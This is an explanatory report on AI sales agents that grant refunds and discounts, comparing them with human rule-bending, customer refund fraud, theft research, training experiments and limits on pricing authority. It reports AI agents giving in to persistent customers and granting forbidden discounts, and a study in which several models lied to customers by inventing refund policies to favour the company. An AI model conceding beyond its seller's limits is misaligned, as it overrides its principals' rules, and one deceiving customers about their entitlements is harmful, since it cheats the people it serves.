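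Employees tend to think such exceptions do some good. *Examining the consequences of customer-oriented deviance in retail* (Mortimer, Fazal-e-Hasan and Strebel, 2021) surveyed 390 frontline workers, apparently the same fashion staff. Those who bent rules for customers considered themselves more reliable, responsive and empathetic, and this went with stronger commitment to their employer. *Achieving favourable customer outcomes through employee deviance* (Boukis, 2023) argues that customers can respond well too, especially when they take an active part in bending the rule.

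Dahling and colleagues found that workers who broke rules to help the firm, colleagues or customers got lower performance ratings from both supervisors and coworkers. Gazzoli, Chaker, Zablah and colleagues (2022), in *Customer-focused voice and rule-breaking in the frontlines*, found that some employees who care strongly about customers speak up for them inside the firm, which improves the employees' performance, while others break rules to help them, which harms it. The net effect on performance can be positive or negative.

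Neither kind of evidence measures profit. Employees have reason to think well of their own exceptions, and a supervisor may mark someone down for breaking a rule even when doing so kept a good customer. The case for occasional exceptions is plausible and is consistent with Beck's distinction between costs and losses, but these studies don't show that a shop earns more by letting staff decide when to make them. An AI agent can do the equivalent of speaking up by passing a sympathetic case to a person instead of granting the refund itself.

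### Cashier and agent compared

Many of the motives that Brady and colleagues found don't apply to an AI agent, which has no friends to favour, takes no tips and can't collect a free cinema ticket after work.

The threat of punishment doesn't carry over to AI agents either. Big Y dismisses any cashier it catches sweethearting, and other cashiers know it, but an agent has no job to lose. A seller can mention penalties in the agent's instructions, but that can backfire, as it did in the toner-buying experiment. Replacing a model that gives too much away stops that model's giveaways but doesn't deter the next one.

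Another difference is that a cashier who covers a barcode knows the shop would object and hides the gift, while Claudius handed out discount codes over Slack, where Anthropic could read every message. An agent that openly grants a forbidden refund is more like the waiter who gives away a dessert and may even tell the manager.

Of the cashiers' motives, the need to be liked is the closest match to the AI agent's behavior, because sycophancy can lead a chat model to please customers in much the same way. Sellers may make the sycophancy worse by scoring agents on customer satisfaction, as approving feedback did in the memory experiments by Xie and colleagues. The agent is therefore probably more like a worker who bends rules to please customers than like a thief.

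Even that worker has advantages an agent lacks. A clerk can look at the broken shade, and may recognise a customer who tells the same story every week. An agent often has only the customer's account. Human exceptions are therefore more likely to go to customers who deserve them, and even if they benefit a shop, an agent's exceptions may not. A clerk can also end an argument by fetching the manager, and the queue behind a customer limits how long anyone can plead. A chat agent usually keeps answering, and models that held out for five turns often gave in by the twenty-fifth.

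In a shop with twenty clerks, some are strict and some are lenient, so a customer who wants an undeserved discount has to find a lenient one. An AI agent may serve every customer with the same model and instructions, so a story that works for one customer may work for hundreds. But the seller can also test the agent on a thousand simulated difficult customers before deploying it, which no employer could do with a job applicant, and a correction to the agent's instructions applies to every conversation at once.

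## What does refund abuse show about the customers who push?

Customers are more likely to cheat a company that has treated them unfairly, that is large, or that they don't expect to deal with again. The amount of money at stake seems to matter much less. The experiments behind these findings predate AI sales agents, but they are the best evidence on why some customers ask for more than a seller owes them.

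### Four customers who want $100 back

Suppose four customers of the lamp shop each want their $100 back. Ana writes that her parcel arrived empty, although the lamp is on her desk. Carl used his lamp for a party and returns it as new. Dina writes that her lamp is ruined, but it only has a small scratch on the base. Erik's lamp doesn't work, and he is writing again after the shop refused him three times.

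Ana is committing refund fraud. Retailers call what Carl did *wardrobing*, after wearing a dress once and sending it back. The National Retail Federation classes it as abuse of the return policy, which is less serious than fraud. The federation treats *bracketing*, such as buying a lamp in three colours in order to return two, as normal shopping, though it is expensive for the shop. Dina is exaggerating a real complaint, but she may not think so, because compensation that looks excessive to a company can seem fair to the customer. Erik is owed money.

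In a chat window, Erik may look worse than Ana because he is angry and repeats himself, while she can be brief and polite. An agent that gives in to persistence will eventually pay him, but it will also pay liars who persist. A firmer agent will turn away more people like Erik. The shop needs to know whether the lamp works, and it can't learn that from how he writes.

### How common return fraud is

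The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) puts American returns at $849.9 billion for 2025, or 15.8% of sales, and estimates that 9% of returns are fraudulent. The federation produced the report with Happy Returns, a UPS company that processes returns for online shops. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 358 e-commerce staff at merchants with revenue of at least $500 million, and 2,006 shoppers who had returned an online purchase in the past year.

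The 9% figure averages merchants' rough estimates of the share of their returns that was fraudulent. It covers only merchants that track return fraud, and it leaves out wardrobing and bracketing. If the average fraudulent return were worth as much as the average honest one, fraudulent returns would total about $76 billion.

Appriss Retail's estimate is higher. Russell (2026), in *Study*, reports that the company put losses from return fraud and abuse at $100 billion for 2025, or 14.2% of the $706 billion in total returns. The company drew on returns linked to 250 million customer identifiers, which is a firmer basis than executives' impressions. But it counts abuse as well as fraud, and it sells services to prevent both. The two estimates of total returns differ by $144 billion, which is more than either estimate of the fraud.

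The federation's older figures are also inconsistent. Security Magazine's *Retailers Estimate Holiday Return Fraud Will Cost Them $3.6 Billion* (2014) describes a survey of 60 retail companies. Fortune (2015) reported a new estimate of $2.2 billion and called it a 15% rise, but a 15% rise from $3.6 billion would have been $4.1 billion.

In Britain, the returns company ReBound analysed a million returned orders. *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud* (Singsit, 2026) describes £29 million over 11 months as "potentially fraudulent", while the headline of *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (Retail Times, 2026) treats the whole sum as lost to fraud. Singsit's description is safer because records can show that a return looks suspicious but rarely that the customer lied.

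Many shoppers admit to abusing returns. In the federation's survey, 27% said they had returned used items, 20% had sent back a different item from the one they bought, and 18% had returned an empty box. About a fifth had sent back fewer items than they claimed, and about a fifth had tampered with a return label. If shoppers did each of the last four things they admitted to once a year, that would be about 0.8 fraudulent returns per shopper per year. Shoppers made roughly six or seven online returns each, so about 12% of returns would be fraudulent, close to the merchants' 9%. But some people answer online surveys carelessly, and even a few of them can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour.

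### Who cheats, and when

A *service guarantee* promises customers their money back, or some other payment, if a service disappoints them. When the guarantee requires no proof, a satisfied customer can collect by claiming to be unhappy. In *Consumer cheating on service guarantees*, Wirtz and Kum (2004) ran three studies of what makes people do this. In all three, the size of the possible gain had no effect on cheating, and people who intended to buy again cheated less.

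Satisfied customers cheated less too, as did people with stronger morals and people who scored high on *self-monitoring*, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to how others will see it. People high in *Machiavellianism*, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, cheated more. They were also a partial exception on money, because the size of the gain affected their cheating in combination with how easy it was to claim or whether they planned to come back. Wirtz and Kum examined satisfaction, morality and the personality traits in only some of their three studies, so those results are less certain than the results on gain and repeat business.

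Wirtz later worked on a larger project about what customers claim after a service has really gone wrong, as it did for Dina. It combined actual claims, in-depth interviews and three experiments. Customers were more likely to claim opportunistically when they thought the outcome or the procedure was unfair, or when staff had treated them badly. They were also more likely to do so when the firm was large or the transaction was a one-off. The project drew partly on the idea that people want to keep seeing themselves as honest. A customer who feels cheated, or who thinks a big company won't miss the money, can take a little extra and still feel honest.

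Shoppers surveyed by the federation gave similar excuses. Of these, 45% thought it acceptable to bend the rules on a return, particularly if they were unhappy with the purchase or believed the retailer could absorb the loss. The figure was 66% among shoppers aged 18 to 30, whose justifications included strict return policies.

If the finding on money holds for AI sellers, a shop that lets its agent pay only small refunds will lose less on each false claim but shouldn't expect fewer of them. Requiring customers to log in may discourage lying more, because a customer with an account and a purchase history has a relationship with the shop to lose, while an anonymous visitor is more like a one-off customer. Customers may also feel less embarrassed lying to software than to a clerk, although none of these studies tested that.

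The findings on fairness suggest that an agent should not be too strict. If the agent refuses Dina any compensation for the scratch, she has a reason to feel wronged and may report the next scratch as a crack.

### What the standard controls remove

Retailers have four common ways to limit refund abuse. Each one stops some false claims, lets others through and inconveniences some honest customers.

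| Control | What it mainly stops | What it misses | Honest customers it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of purchase | Refunds on stolen lamps or lamps from another shop | Ana and Carl, who both really bought a lamp | People who lost the receipt or received the lamp as a gift |
| Refund to the original means of payment | Turning stolen goods, or goods bought with someone else's card, into cash | False claims by the real buyer | People who have since closed the account |
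| Inspection before payment | Empty boxes, cheaper substitutes and visibly used goods | Ana, who claims she has nothing to send back | Everyone, because they wait longer for the money |
| Limit on claims per customer | One person claiming again and again | First claims, and people who use several names | Customers who were unlucky with several orders |

A missing receipt is a weak sign of fraud. In the federation's 2015 survey, retailers estimated that about 10% of returns without a receipt were fraudulent, compared with 3.5% of holiday returns in general. By that estimate, a shop that refused every return without a receipt would turn away about nine honest customers for each dishonest one. Most shops asked for identification instead, which also helps them track how many claims each person makes.

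WSB-TV's *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* (2026) reports that workers at a Happy Returns warehouse in California photograph and scan suspicious returns. An AI system flags items that don't seem to match what the customer bought, and a worker makes the final decision. The typical case is a "decoy return", in which someone buys an expensive product and sends back a cheaper one that looks similar. The company says staff catch most fraud earlier, at the counters where customers drop off their returns.

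All four controls rely on something other than the customer's story, such as the order record or the lamp itself. They can therefore help a shop whose agent is easy to persuade, as long as the agent can't skip them. If the agent only asks whether the customer has a receipt and accepts a yes, the shop has no control.

### What strictness costs

Because most people who ask for a refund are honest, even a fairly accurate check can refuse more honest customers than dishonest ones. Say the lamp shop gets 1,000 refund requests and 9% of them, or 90, are false. Its check catches 80% of the false requests and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest ones. It would refuse 72 dishonest customers and 91 honest ones.

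Stopping the 72 false claims saves $7,200. Suppose the 91 honest customers eventually get their money back, for example by disputing the charge with their bank, but each buys three fewer lamps in the future. At $30 profit a lamp, the shop loses $8,190, which is more than the check saves. If the check wrongly refused only 5% of honest requests, the loss would fall to about $4,100, less than the $7,200 saved. PYMNTS's *AI Helps Merchants Stop Holiday Fraud Without Losing Good Customers* (2026) similarly argues that during the holiday shopping season, a retailer may profit most from the approach to fraud that drives away the least legitimate business.

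Many merchants now discourage returns by charging for them. In the federation's 2025 survey, 72% had started charging for at least one way of returning goods in the past year. Merchants were split on how this affected fraud, with 42% reporting that it fell and 44% that it rose. They also reported more complaints (47%), lost customers (37%) and lower sales (24%) as a result.

Shoppers' answers suggest the same thing, but should be read with caution. The report states that 57% of shoppers won't buy from a retailer again after paying for a return. But the survey asked whether they had *ever* decided not to shop with a retailer after it began charging, and someone who did so once may still pay return fees elsewhere. Happy Returns also has an interest in the answers. One question described a service much like its own, with free returns, no packaging and immediate refunds at a nearby location,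 and 86% said it would make them more likely to shop with a retailer.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 review by Narayan Janakiraman, Holly Syrdal and Ryan Freling, which pooled the results of 21 papers on return policies. Lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Returns were lower when customers had more time to send goods back, and higher when stores accepted more kinds of goods, such as sale items.

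A shop can't apply this directly to an agent that gives away refunds. A published 60-day return policy attracts buyers because they can read it before they pay. A refund granted only after an hour of argument can't have influenced the purchase, and the money goes to whoever argues longest. A shop that wants to be generous would probably do better to put generous terms in its policy, so that Erik benefits as much as someone who enjoys haggling.

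### When asking costs almost nothing

If a customer values her time at $20 an hour, half an hour on hold takes $10 worth of it. A 5% chance of a $10 discount is worth only 50 cents, so she won't bother to call. A 30-second chat message takes about 17 cents' worth of her time, so it makes sense to ask. She can also ask again, which improves her chances. Having her own AI assistant ask takes even less of her time.

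When asking for a refund takes little effort, honest customers benefit too. WSOC-TV's *'Amazing': Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026) describes Suuz Martines, who had paid thousands of dollars up front to a spa that then shut down. She said that Synchrony Bank, which was behind her voucher, turned down her dispute for months. She then described the case to ChatGPT, which suggested phrasing, supporting documents, possible legal grounds and a script for phone calls. She said the bank's approval arrived five days later. The station had also been asking the bank about her case, so ChatGPT's advice may not be the only reason for the approval.

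Someone with a false claim can get the same help. A clear, well-documented letter used to take some effort, so it was a small sign that the customer was serious. Now Ana can produce one as easily as Erik. If her wording works, others can copy it, and an AI can rephrase the story each time so the copies don't look alike.

Customers can also use AI to fake evidence. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports that a customer of a Los Angeles pizzeria used AI to make a photo of a burnt pizza and demanded a full refund, but the owner spotted the fake. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a café accused a customer of using an AI-generated photo to get a refund on a delivery. These are single cases that the businesses noticed and made public, so they can't show how many fakes succeed.

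Both businesses sell food, which is probably not a coincidence. The lamp shop can ask for a broken lamp back before it gives a refund. A restaurant can't practically do that with a burnt pizza, so it has little to go on except the photo, the customer's history and what the driver remembers.

Retailers also use AI. In the federation's survey, 85% of merchants used it to find or prevent return fraud. Of all those surveyed, 45% called the tools effective and 40% reported mixed results. Those ratings are opinions, and the survey didn't measure how many honest customers the tools flagged. Fake photos increase the risk to honest customers, because once a restaurant stops trusting photos, a customer whose pizza really did arrive burnt may have no other way to prove it.

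## Is the problem motive or opportunity?

Research on employee theft supports both motive and opportunity as explanations. In the best experiment, some call-centre workers began cheating as soon as nobody seemed to be checking, while many others stayed honest. The remedy for an AI agent that gives too much away depends on the cause. A seller can change the agent's inclinations with a better-trained model or better instructions, or reduce its opportunities by restricting its tools.

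### Reasons to steal

The American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). He concluded that trusted employees stole when they had a money problem they felt they couldn't tell anyone about, saw a way to solve it secretly, and could describe the theft to themselves in a way that kept their self-respect, often as a loan. Fraud examiners now call these three conditions the *fraud triangle* of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

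Suppose a clerk at the lamp shop owes $500 in rent, counts the till alone at closing time, and plans to "borrow" from it until payday. Counting alone gives the clerk an opportunity, but in Cressey's explanation the debt and the excuse matter just as much. A manager who accepts this explanation will ask about debts, pay and grievances as well as who counts the till.

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied theft at three plants of an American manufacturer that had lost two large contracts. The company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants and left it unchanged at the third. At one of the plants with a pay cut, the company's president spent about 90 minutes explaining it, showed charts of the company's finances and apologised repeatedly. At the other, a vice-president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, with little explanation and no apology.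 Staff from headquarters counted tools and supplies every week, and Greenberg treated whatever they couldn't account for as theft.

During the pay cut, the theft rate was 8.9% at the plant with the brief announcement, 5.7% at the plant with the full explanation and 3.7% at the plant with normal pay. The three plants had similar rates before and after the cut. Nothing in the study suggests that access to the stock changed, so motive is the likely explanation.

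Resentment probably doesn't explain all the losses, though. Workers who heard the full explanation didn't rate their pay as less fair than before, yet more stock went missing at their plant than at the one with normal pay. Some may have needed the money. Each condition also covered only one plant, so other differences between the plants could have affected the results. The two announcements differed in length, detail, sympathy and the speaker's rank, so Greenberg couldn't tell which of these helped.

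Clara Chen and Tatiana Sandino found in 2012 that convenience stores paying more than their local competitors tended to lose less to employee theft. Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says* reports their reasoning that better-paid workers are happier with their employer and have more to lose if they steal, and that better-paying stores may attract more honest people. It adds that the savings on theft may not cover the full cost of a raise. Of these explanations, only greater happiness is clearly about motive. Having more to lose is a deterrent, and attracting honest applicants changes who works in the store rather than how workers feel.

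Comparison with other people's pay can influence cheating more than the money to be gained. In an experiment that the business association CBIA describes in *Employees Might Cheat More for Less*, people earned either 5 or 25 cents for each answer they reported as correct. When the rates were public, those earning 5 cents cheated more often, although each false answer earned them less. But in *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, neither pay fairness nor job satisfaction predicted how much theft employees saw. Whether employees thought the restaurant's procedures were fair and how wrong they considered theft to be did predict it.

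### Changing the setting

In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed *routine activity theory*, which holds that a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target in the same place, with no capable guardian to stop it. They used the theory to explain why crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War even as people grew richer. More homes stood empty during the day, and more of the goods inside were light enough to carry off, so theft could rise even if the number of people willing to steal stayed the same.

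The British criminologist Ronald Clarke turned similar ideas into a practical method called *situational crime prevention*. He thought the setting of a crime was often easier to change than people's characters. A shop can make theft harder, riskier or less rewarding without learning anything about its staff. The lamp shop might lock up its most expensive lamps, put a second person on the closing count and keep less cash in the till.

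Clarke and his colleagues later added removing excuses, for example with a sign stating that staff discounts are for staff only. Such excuses are close to what Cressey called rationalisation, so the two approaches overlap. The usual objection to changing the setting is that a determined thief will find another way, which criminologists call *displacement*.

Clark and Hollinger (1983) collected evidence relevant to both explanations in an anonymous survey of American retailers, hospitals and manufacturers. Replies came from 9,175 employees of 47 organisations, a response rate of 54%. About 35% of the retail staff admitted some kind of theft in the previous year. Misuse of the staff discount was by far the most common kind, admitted by 29%, while 3% said they had deliberately undercharged on a purchase.

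The survey also covered whether employees expected to be caught if they stole and how they thought management would react. The table shows the share of women over 25, the largest group, who reported above-average theft.

| | Expected a milder reaction | Expected a harsher reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Thought detection unlikely | 45% | 31% |
| Thought detection likely | 17% | 10% |

The risk of detection made more difference than the punishment. Across the whole sample, employees who thought detection unlikely had about 3.5 times the odds of above-average theft, compared with 1.9 times for those who expected a milder reaction. Fear of consequences deterred younger staff less, perhaps because they had less to lose. Among men aged 25 or under who expected both detection and a harsh reaction, 33% still reported above-average theft.

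These figures can't show that the risk of detection kept people honest. Someone who has stolen for months without trouble learns that detection is unlikely, so this belief may be as much a result of theft as a cause. The survey also found that dissatisfied employees stole more often, which suggests that motive matters. Theft was most common in jobs with the freest access to goods, such as sales clerk and nurse, which suggests that opportunity matters too.

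### When the call-backs seemed to stop

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) has stronger evidence, because the employer it studied deliberately varied how closely it appeared to check its staff. The company raised money for charities from 16 call centres. Staff earned a bonus for exceeding a target, so they could gain by reporting pledges that no donor had made. To discourage this, the company called back some of the donors and deducted false pledges from the next pay packet. The study covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

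In June 1994 the company began calling back 25% of donors at four centres, up from 10%, but passed on only some of the results. At first it passed on none at one centre, so the checks there seemed to have stopped. Neither the staff nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore count suspicious pledges even where staff thought nobody was checking.

Across all 16 centres, suspicious pledges averaged about 2 for every 100 that donors confirmed. The figure rose by about 3 in the week after a centre's visible checks fell to zero. Some donors had really pledged and then changed their minds, which a caller can't easily be blamed for. Those cases didn't surge at the centre where the checks seemed to have stopped, so the extra suspicious pledges were probably dishonest.

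Many workers didn't take advantage, however. At that centre, 16 of the 39 workers sampled had more suspicious pledges than the week before. At the other three centres, 24 of 117 also had more, so chance probably explains part of the increase. Over the whole experiment, the typical worker had almost no suspicious pledges in a week, while those near the top of the range had about three to ten.

Workers' opinions of the company also made a difference. Each suspicious pledge that went unreported led to about 1.6 more the next week among workers with a poor opinion of their employer, compared with 0.9 among those with a good opinion.

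Motive and opportunity both mattered, because the effect of an opportunity depended on who had it. Cheating rose when the company changed only the visible checks, which supports controlling opportunity. But some workers stayed honest anyway, and those who felt well treated reacted less strongly, which supports the emphasis on motive.

One result fits neither account neatly. Workers who would struggle to find a similar job reacted more strongly to an unreported pledge than other workers did, with 1.3 more the next week compared with 0.7. If workers were weighing costs against benefits, this group should have been the most careful. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some of them had poor job prospects because they had trouble controlling their impulses, but call this explanation highly speculative.

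An employer can also create the motive. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a separate experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on how they performed against one another made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage.

### Disposition and tools

For an AI sales agent, motive means its *disposition*, or what its training and instructions incline it to do. Opportunity means what its tools permit. For example, the lamp shop's agent may have a disposition to give sad customers their money back whatever the policy, and the opportunity to do so because its refund tool accepts any amount.

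The fraud triangle fits an AI agent loosely. The agent has no debts to put it under pressure, but a customer can apply pressure by pleading, and can often supply the rationalisation too with a story that seems to fit an exception. Routine activity theory fits better if the customer is the likely offender and the agent is the guardian. Training can make the agent a better guardian, and a limit on the refund tool protects the money when the agent fails.

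Clarke argued for changing the setting partly because people are hard to change. A shop can screen applicants for traits that predict sweethearting, or pay its staff more, but it can't change a clerk's character. This reason is much weaker for AI agents, because a developer can retrain a model and copy the result to every shop that uses it.

The rest of his argument still applies. Nobody can test a model against every story customers will invent, and every copy of a retrained model gets any remaining weakness along with the improvement. A limit in the refund tool works even when the model fails in a way its developer didn't anticipate. Limits may also have fewer side effects on software than on people. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, monitoring can harm the morale of employees who weren't cheating, but there is no sign that a refund limit makes a model less diligent.

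### Training a firmer seller

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, changed a seller's disposition using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The seller, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, bargained with three buyers at once and had seven messages to divide among them.

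The score was the share of the gap between cost and list price that the seller kept. For a lamp that costs the shop $70 and lists at $100, a sale at $85 would score 0.5. Ending without a deal scored 0, and offering or accepting a price below cost scored −1. The seller's software didn't raise below-cost offers to an acceptable price, so the model had to learn the price floor from the penalty.

The researchers then tested the seller twice on each of 128 products that weren't in its training data. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with its reasoning set to high, which was the best-scoring untrained model.

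| | Qwen3 before training | Qwen3 after training | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered or accepted a price below cost | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Made a deal | 35.5% | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| Share of the gap kept, when it made a deal | 5% | 70% | 18% |

Since GPT-5.1 never sold below cost either, a strong general model may not need special training to stay above a simple price floor. Training made a larger difference to the selling price. On a baby product that listed at $34.99 and cost $18.75, the untrained seller dealt with only one buyer and settled for $19.00. The trained seller tried all three buyers and got $32.50.

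The model learned not to sell below cost long before it learned to bargain. Its rate of below-cost sales fell from about 25% to 0.5% in the first 12 of 72 training steps, while it was still selling at little more than cost. A developer could therefore stop an agent from making unauthorised sales and still have one that concedes almost everything it is allowed to.

Zero failures in 256 negotiations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a true failure rate of about 1% could produce the same result. The buyers haggled, but they weren't designed to pose as the owner or forge board minutes. Software also discarded any bid above a buyer's budget and made the model try again. Liu and colleagues thus relied on training to control the seller and on software to control the buyers' bids, but they didn't compare the two methods.

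In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to protect their principals in other ways. One task was to withhold information the other side could exploit, such as a budget or a deadline. During training, another model read each reply and tried to infer the private facts. The agent scored well if it made progress on its task and the other model could infer little.

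Leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 37% to 6%. The models weren't just refusing to talk, because they also became 5 to 11 points better at the task. When Huang and colleagues introduced an opponent that two of the models hadn't met in training, more than 80% of the improvement remained.

The other task was to decide well despite fake endorsements and false urgency. Training raised the rate of correct decisions by 12 to 29 percentage points, but the trained models still chose wrongly 20% to 34% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which didn't have this training, chose wrongly only 12% of the time. The experiment didn't include discounts or refunds, so it is only indirect evidence about concessions. An agent that hides its price floor and ignores an invented deadline should be harder to talk down, but nobody measured that.

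Improving general ability didn't improve loyalty. When Huang and colleagues trained one of the models on school maths problems instead, it got better at maths but worse at both loyalty tasks.

Instructions are easier to change than training, but their effect is less predictable. Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to think about their principal's interests before replying. It cut Llama's leakage from 37% to 19% but had no effect on another small model, Marin 8B. GPT-5.5 leaked a little less but made slightly worse decisions. Repeating the rules had similarly uneven effects in the CRAFT airline tests. Anthropic credits better instructions with reducing Claudius's discounts, but so much else in the shop had changed that their separate effect is unclear.

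### Lying to protect the seller

An agent that tries harder to protect its owner may harm honest customers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tested this with 18 models and 112 customer-service cases, including refunds, security deposits and billing disputes. In 64 of the cases, the written policy entitled the customer to what they wanted. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to check that it could work out the right answer, and counted only the cases where it could. They then gave the model a private business reason to favor the company, without telling it to lie.

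Some models lied to customers anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in just over half of these cases, and the average across all 18 models was about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did. When the researchers explicitly told the models to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation, the average rose to about 69%, but GPT-5.5 never lied.

A common method was to invent a policy. Erik might ask the lamp shop for his $100 back because his lamp doesn't work, and the agent might answer that the shop doesn't refund lamps after the box is opened. If no such rule exists, the agent has saved the shop $100 by cheating him. Erik could then bring a claim against the shop for misleading him, as a customer did against Air Canada.

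Among the 11 models that lied most, 58% of lies succeeded against simulated customers who began with a lot of trust in the agent, compared with about 18% against those who began with little. The simulation made trusting customers less likely to check the policy, so the exact figures may not apply to real shoppers.

The lies in this test came from a business incentive in the instructions, not from training an agent to be loyal. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers with a few open models, training the models to favour the company didn't significantly increase lying, while training them to be honest reduced it. Huang and colleagues checked samples of their own models' replies and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them, with similar rates before and after training.

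That is reassuring, but the small bargaining model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit did become less honest. The effect may therefore depend on what the training rewards. A seller that tells its agent to protect the margin should check whether the agent still tells customers the truth about what they can claim.

### Testing both at once

Suppose 1,000 customers each ask the lamp shop for a $100 refund they have no right to. An ordinary model gives in to 20% of them, and a specially trained one to 5%. The shop can also set its refund tool to pay no more than $25 per customer. If every successful customer then gets $25, the shop's losses would be:

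| | No limit | $25 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Trained model | $5,000 | $1,250 |

In this invented example, training and the limit each save $15,000 on their own. Once the shop has one, adding the other saves only $3,750 more. A company that already had either one might therefore conclude that the other hardly matters.

None of the experiments described so far varies both the model's training and the limit on its tools. To separate motive from opportunity, researchers would have to test differently trained models, each with and without the limit, using the same customers, stories and number of attempts. Comparing the same model with and without the limit would show how much of the loss comes from opportunity. Comparing the different models under the limit would show how much disposition still matters.

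The test should also include stories that weren't in the model's training data. If a new story worked on the trained model 80% of the time, the shop would lose $80,000 without the limit and $20,000 with it. Researchers would also need to include customers like Erik and count the valid refunds each version refused and the false explanations it gave. The $25 limit would leave him $75 short even if the agent assessed his case correctly, unless a person could approve the rest.

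## What do discount limits and approval chains prevent?

A limit in the payment software stops an AI sales agent from paying out more than the seller allows, even if a customer persuades it to. The limit doesn't stop small concessions from adding up, and limiting one kind of concession can lead the agent to grant another kind instead. Requiring a second AI's approval did little to protect Anthropic's office shop, because the AI manager granted most requests for lenient treatment.

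### How much freedom to give a salesperson

Companies have long had to decide how far their human staff may cut prices. In 1979 Stephenson, Cron and Frazier published a survey of 108 firms that sold medical supplies and equipment. About 29% of the firms allowed no departure from the list price, 48% allowed it within limits and 23% set no limits.

The firms that gave salespeople the least pricing authority had the highest gross margins and the highest profits after paying their salespeople, according to Joseph (2001), in *On the Optimality of Delegating Pricing Authority to the Sales Force*. Theory had predicted the opposite, since salespeople know their customers better than head office does. Commissions in the industry studied depended on margins, so a deep discount cut the salesperson's own pay.

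Joseph suggests that some salespeople offer a discount instead of working to sell. Buyers also press harder when they know a salesperson can lower the price, and an old rule among purchasing staff is to find out whether the salesperson can, then insist on a reduction. An AI agent doesn't tire of selling, but a discount is also the easiest way for it to end an argument.

The survey can't show that limits caused the higher margins. A firm with a very desirable product may have little need for discounts, and so little reason to let its staff offer them. Results from later surveys have also differed. Frenzen, Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *Delegation of pricing authority to the sales force*, studied 181 German engineering companies and found that those that gave salespeople more pricing authority did better, especially in uncertain markets.

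Homburg, Jensen and Hahn found in *How to Organize Pricing?* (2012) that profit was highest where salespeople had a medium amount of freedom over prices. They surveyed executives at 338 companies that supply other businesses, and had independent profit figures for 124 of them. Sales growth, which they could measure at 187 companies, kept rising with more freedom. A seller that judges its AI agent by sales growth could therefore give it more freedom than is good for profit.

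*The Performance Impact of the Organization of Pricing in B2B Firms* (Homburg and Hahn, 2012), a summary of the same research, lists a risk that closely resembles concession creep. News of a weak salesperson's concessions can leak and undermine other salespeople's prices. The list comes from earlier literature, and the survey didn't measure how often this happens.

Gangadhar's *Effectiveness of Price Delegation* compared two vehicle dealerships in India over five years and 15,746 sales. One required a manager's approval for every discount throughout. From the third year, the other let salespeople set discounts themselves, but only up to the commission they had earned that month on extras such as insurance and accessories. Any discount came out of that commission.

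Monthly sales at the second dealership were about 36 higher than the first dealership's results would predict, and monthly gross profit was about 372,000 rupees higher. But the second dealership introduced the commission on extras at the same time as the new discount rule, so the commission may explain part of the improvement. With only two dealerships, a local change at either one could also have affected the result.

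The Indian rule works like a concession budget that salespeople fund from their own earnings. An AI agent has no earnings to protect, so a budget can limit how much it gives away but won't make it more careful.

### Two million car loans

The most detailed evidence that discretion can raise profit comes from car loans. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, 2015) studied more than 2.1 million loans that an American lender approved from 2009 onwards. The lender set an interest rate for each loan. The car dealer who arranged the loan could then charge the customer a different rate, up to two percentage points higher, and keep the difference.

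Dealers raised the rate on about 42% of loans and lowered it on 19%, excluding loans with promotional rates. Phillips and colleagues estimated that average profit would have been about 9% to 11% lower at the lender's own rates, after accounting for how customers would have responded to them.

On loans to the riskiest borrowers, though, the dealers cut rates by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and the lender would have earned about 2% more at its own rates. Like an AI agent, they didn't directly bear the losses. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the dealers therefore took less account of the risk that a borrower would fail to pay.

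Better central prices would have earned more than the dealers' discretion did. The researchers estimated that rates calculated to maximise profit would have raised profit by 20% in the last year of data. Letting dealers adjust those rates would have added less than one percentage point.

But central control doesn't guarantee good prices. The researchers also studied an online lender that allowed no discretion, and estimated that it could have earned 38% more, mostly by charging less. These profit figures all come from statistical models of what customers would have done, not from an experiment. Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, which sells pricing software to lenders.

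These results give only limited support for letting an AI agent bargain. The dealers met their customers and raised prices more often than they cut them, whereas Anthropic's first shop agent raised a price in response to demand only once. A seller may gain more by improving its standard prices than by letting an agent adjust them in each conversation. Letting staff set prices customer by customer can also create legal risks, because they may charge some groups more. Phillips and colleagues note that American car lenders have faced class actions over this.

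### Five kinds of limit

Suppose the lamp shop wants its agent to settle small complaints without giving much away. It could limit the agent in five ways:

- The shop writes a rule in the instructions, such as "never refund more than $20". The model reads the rule along with the customer's messages and decides what to do.
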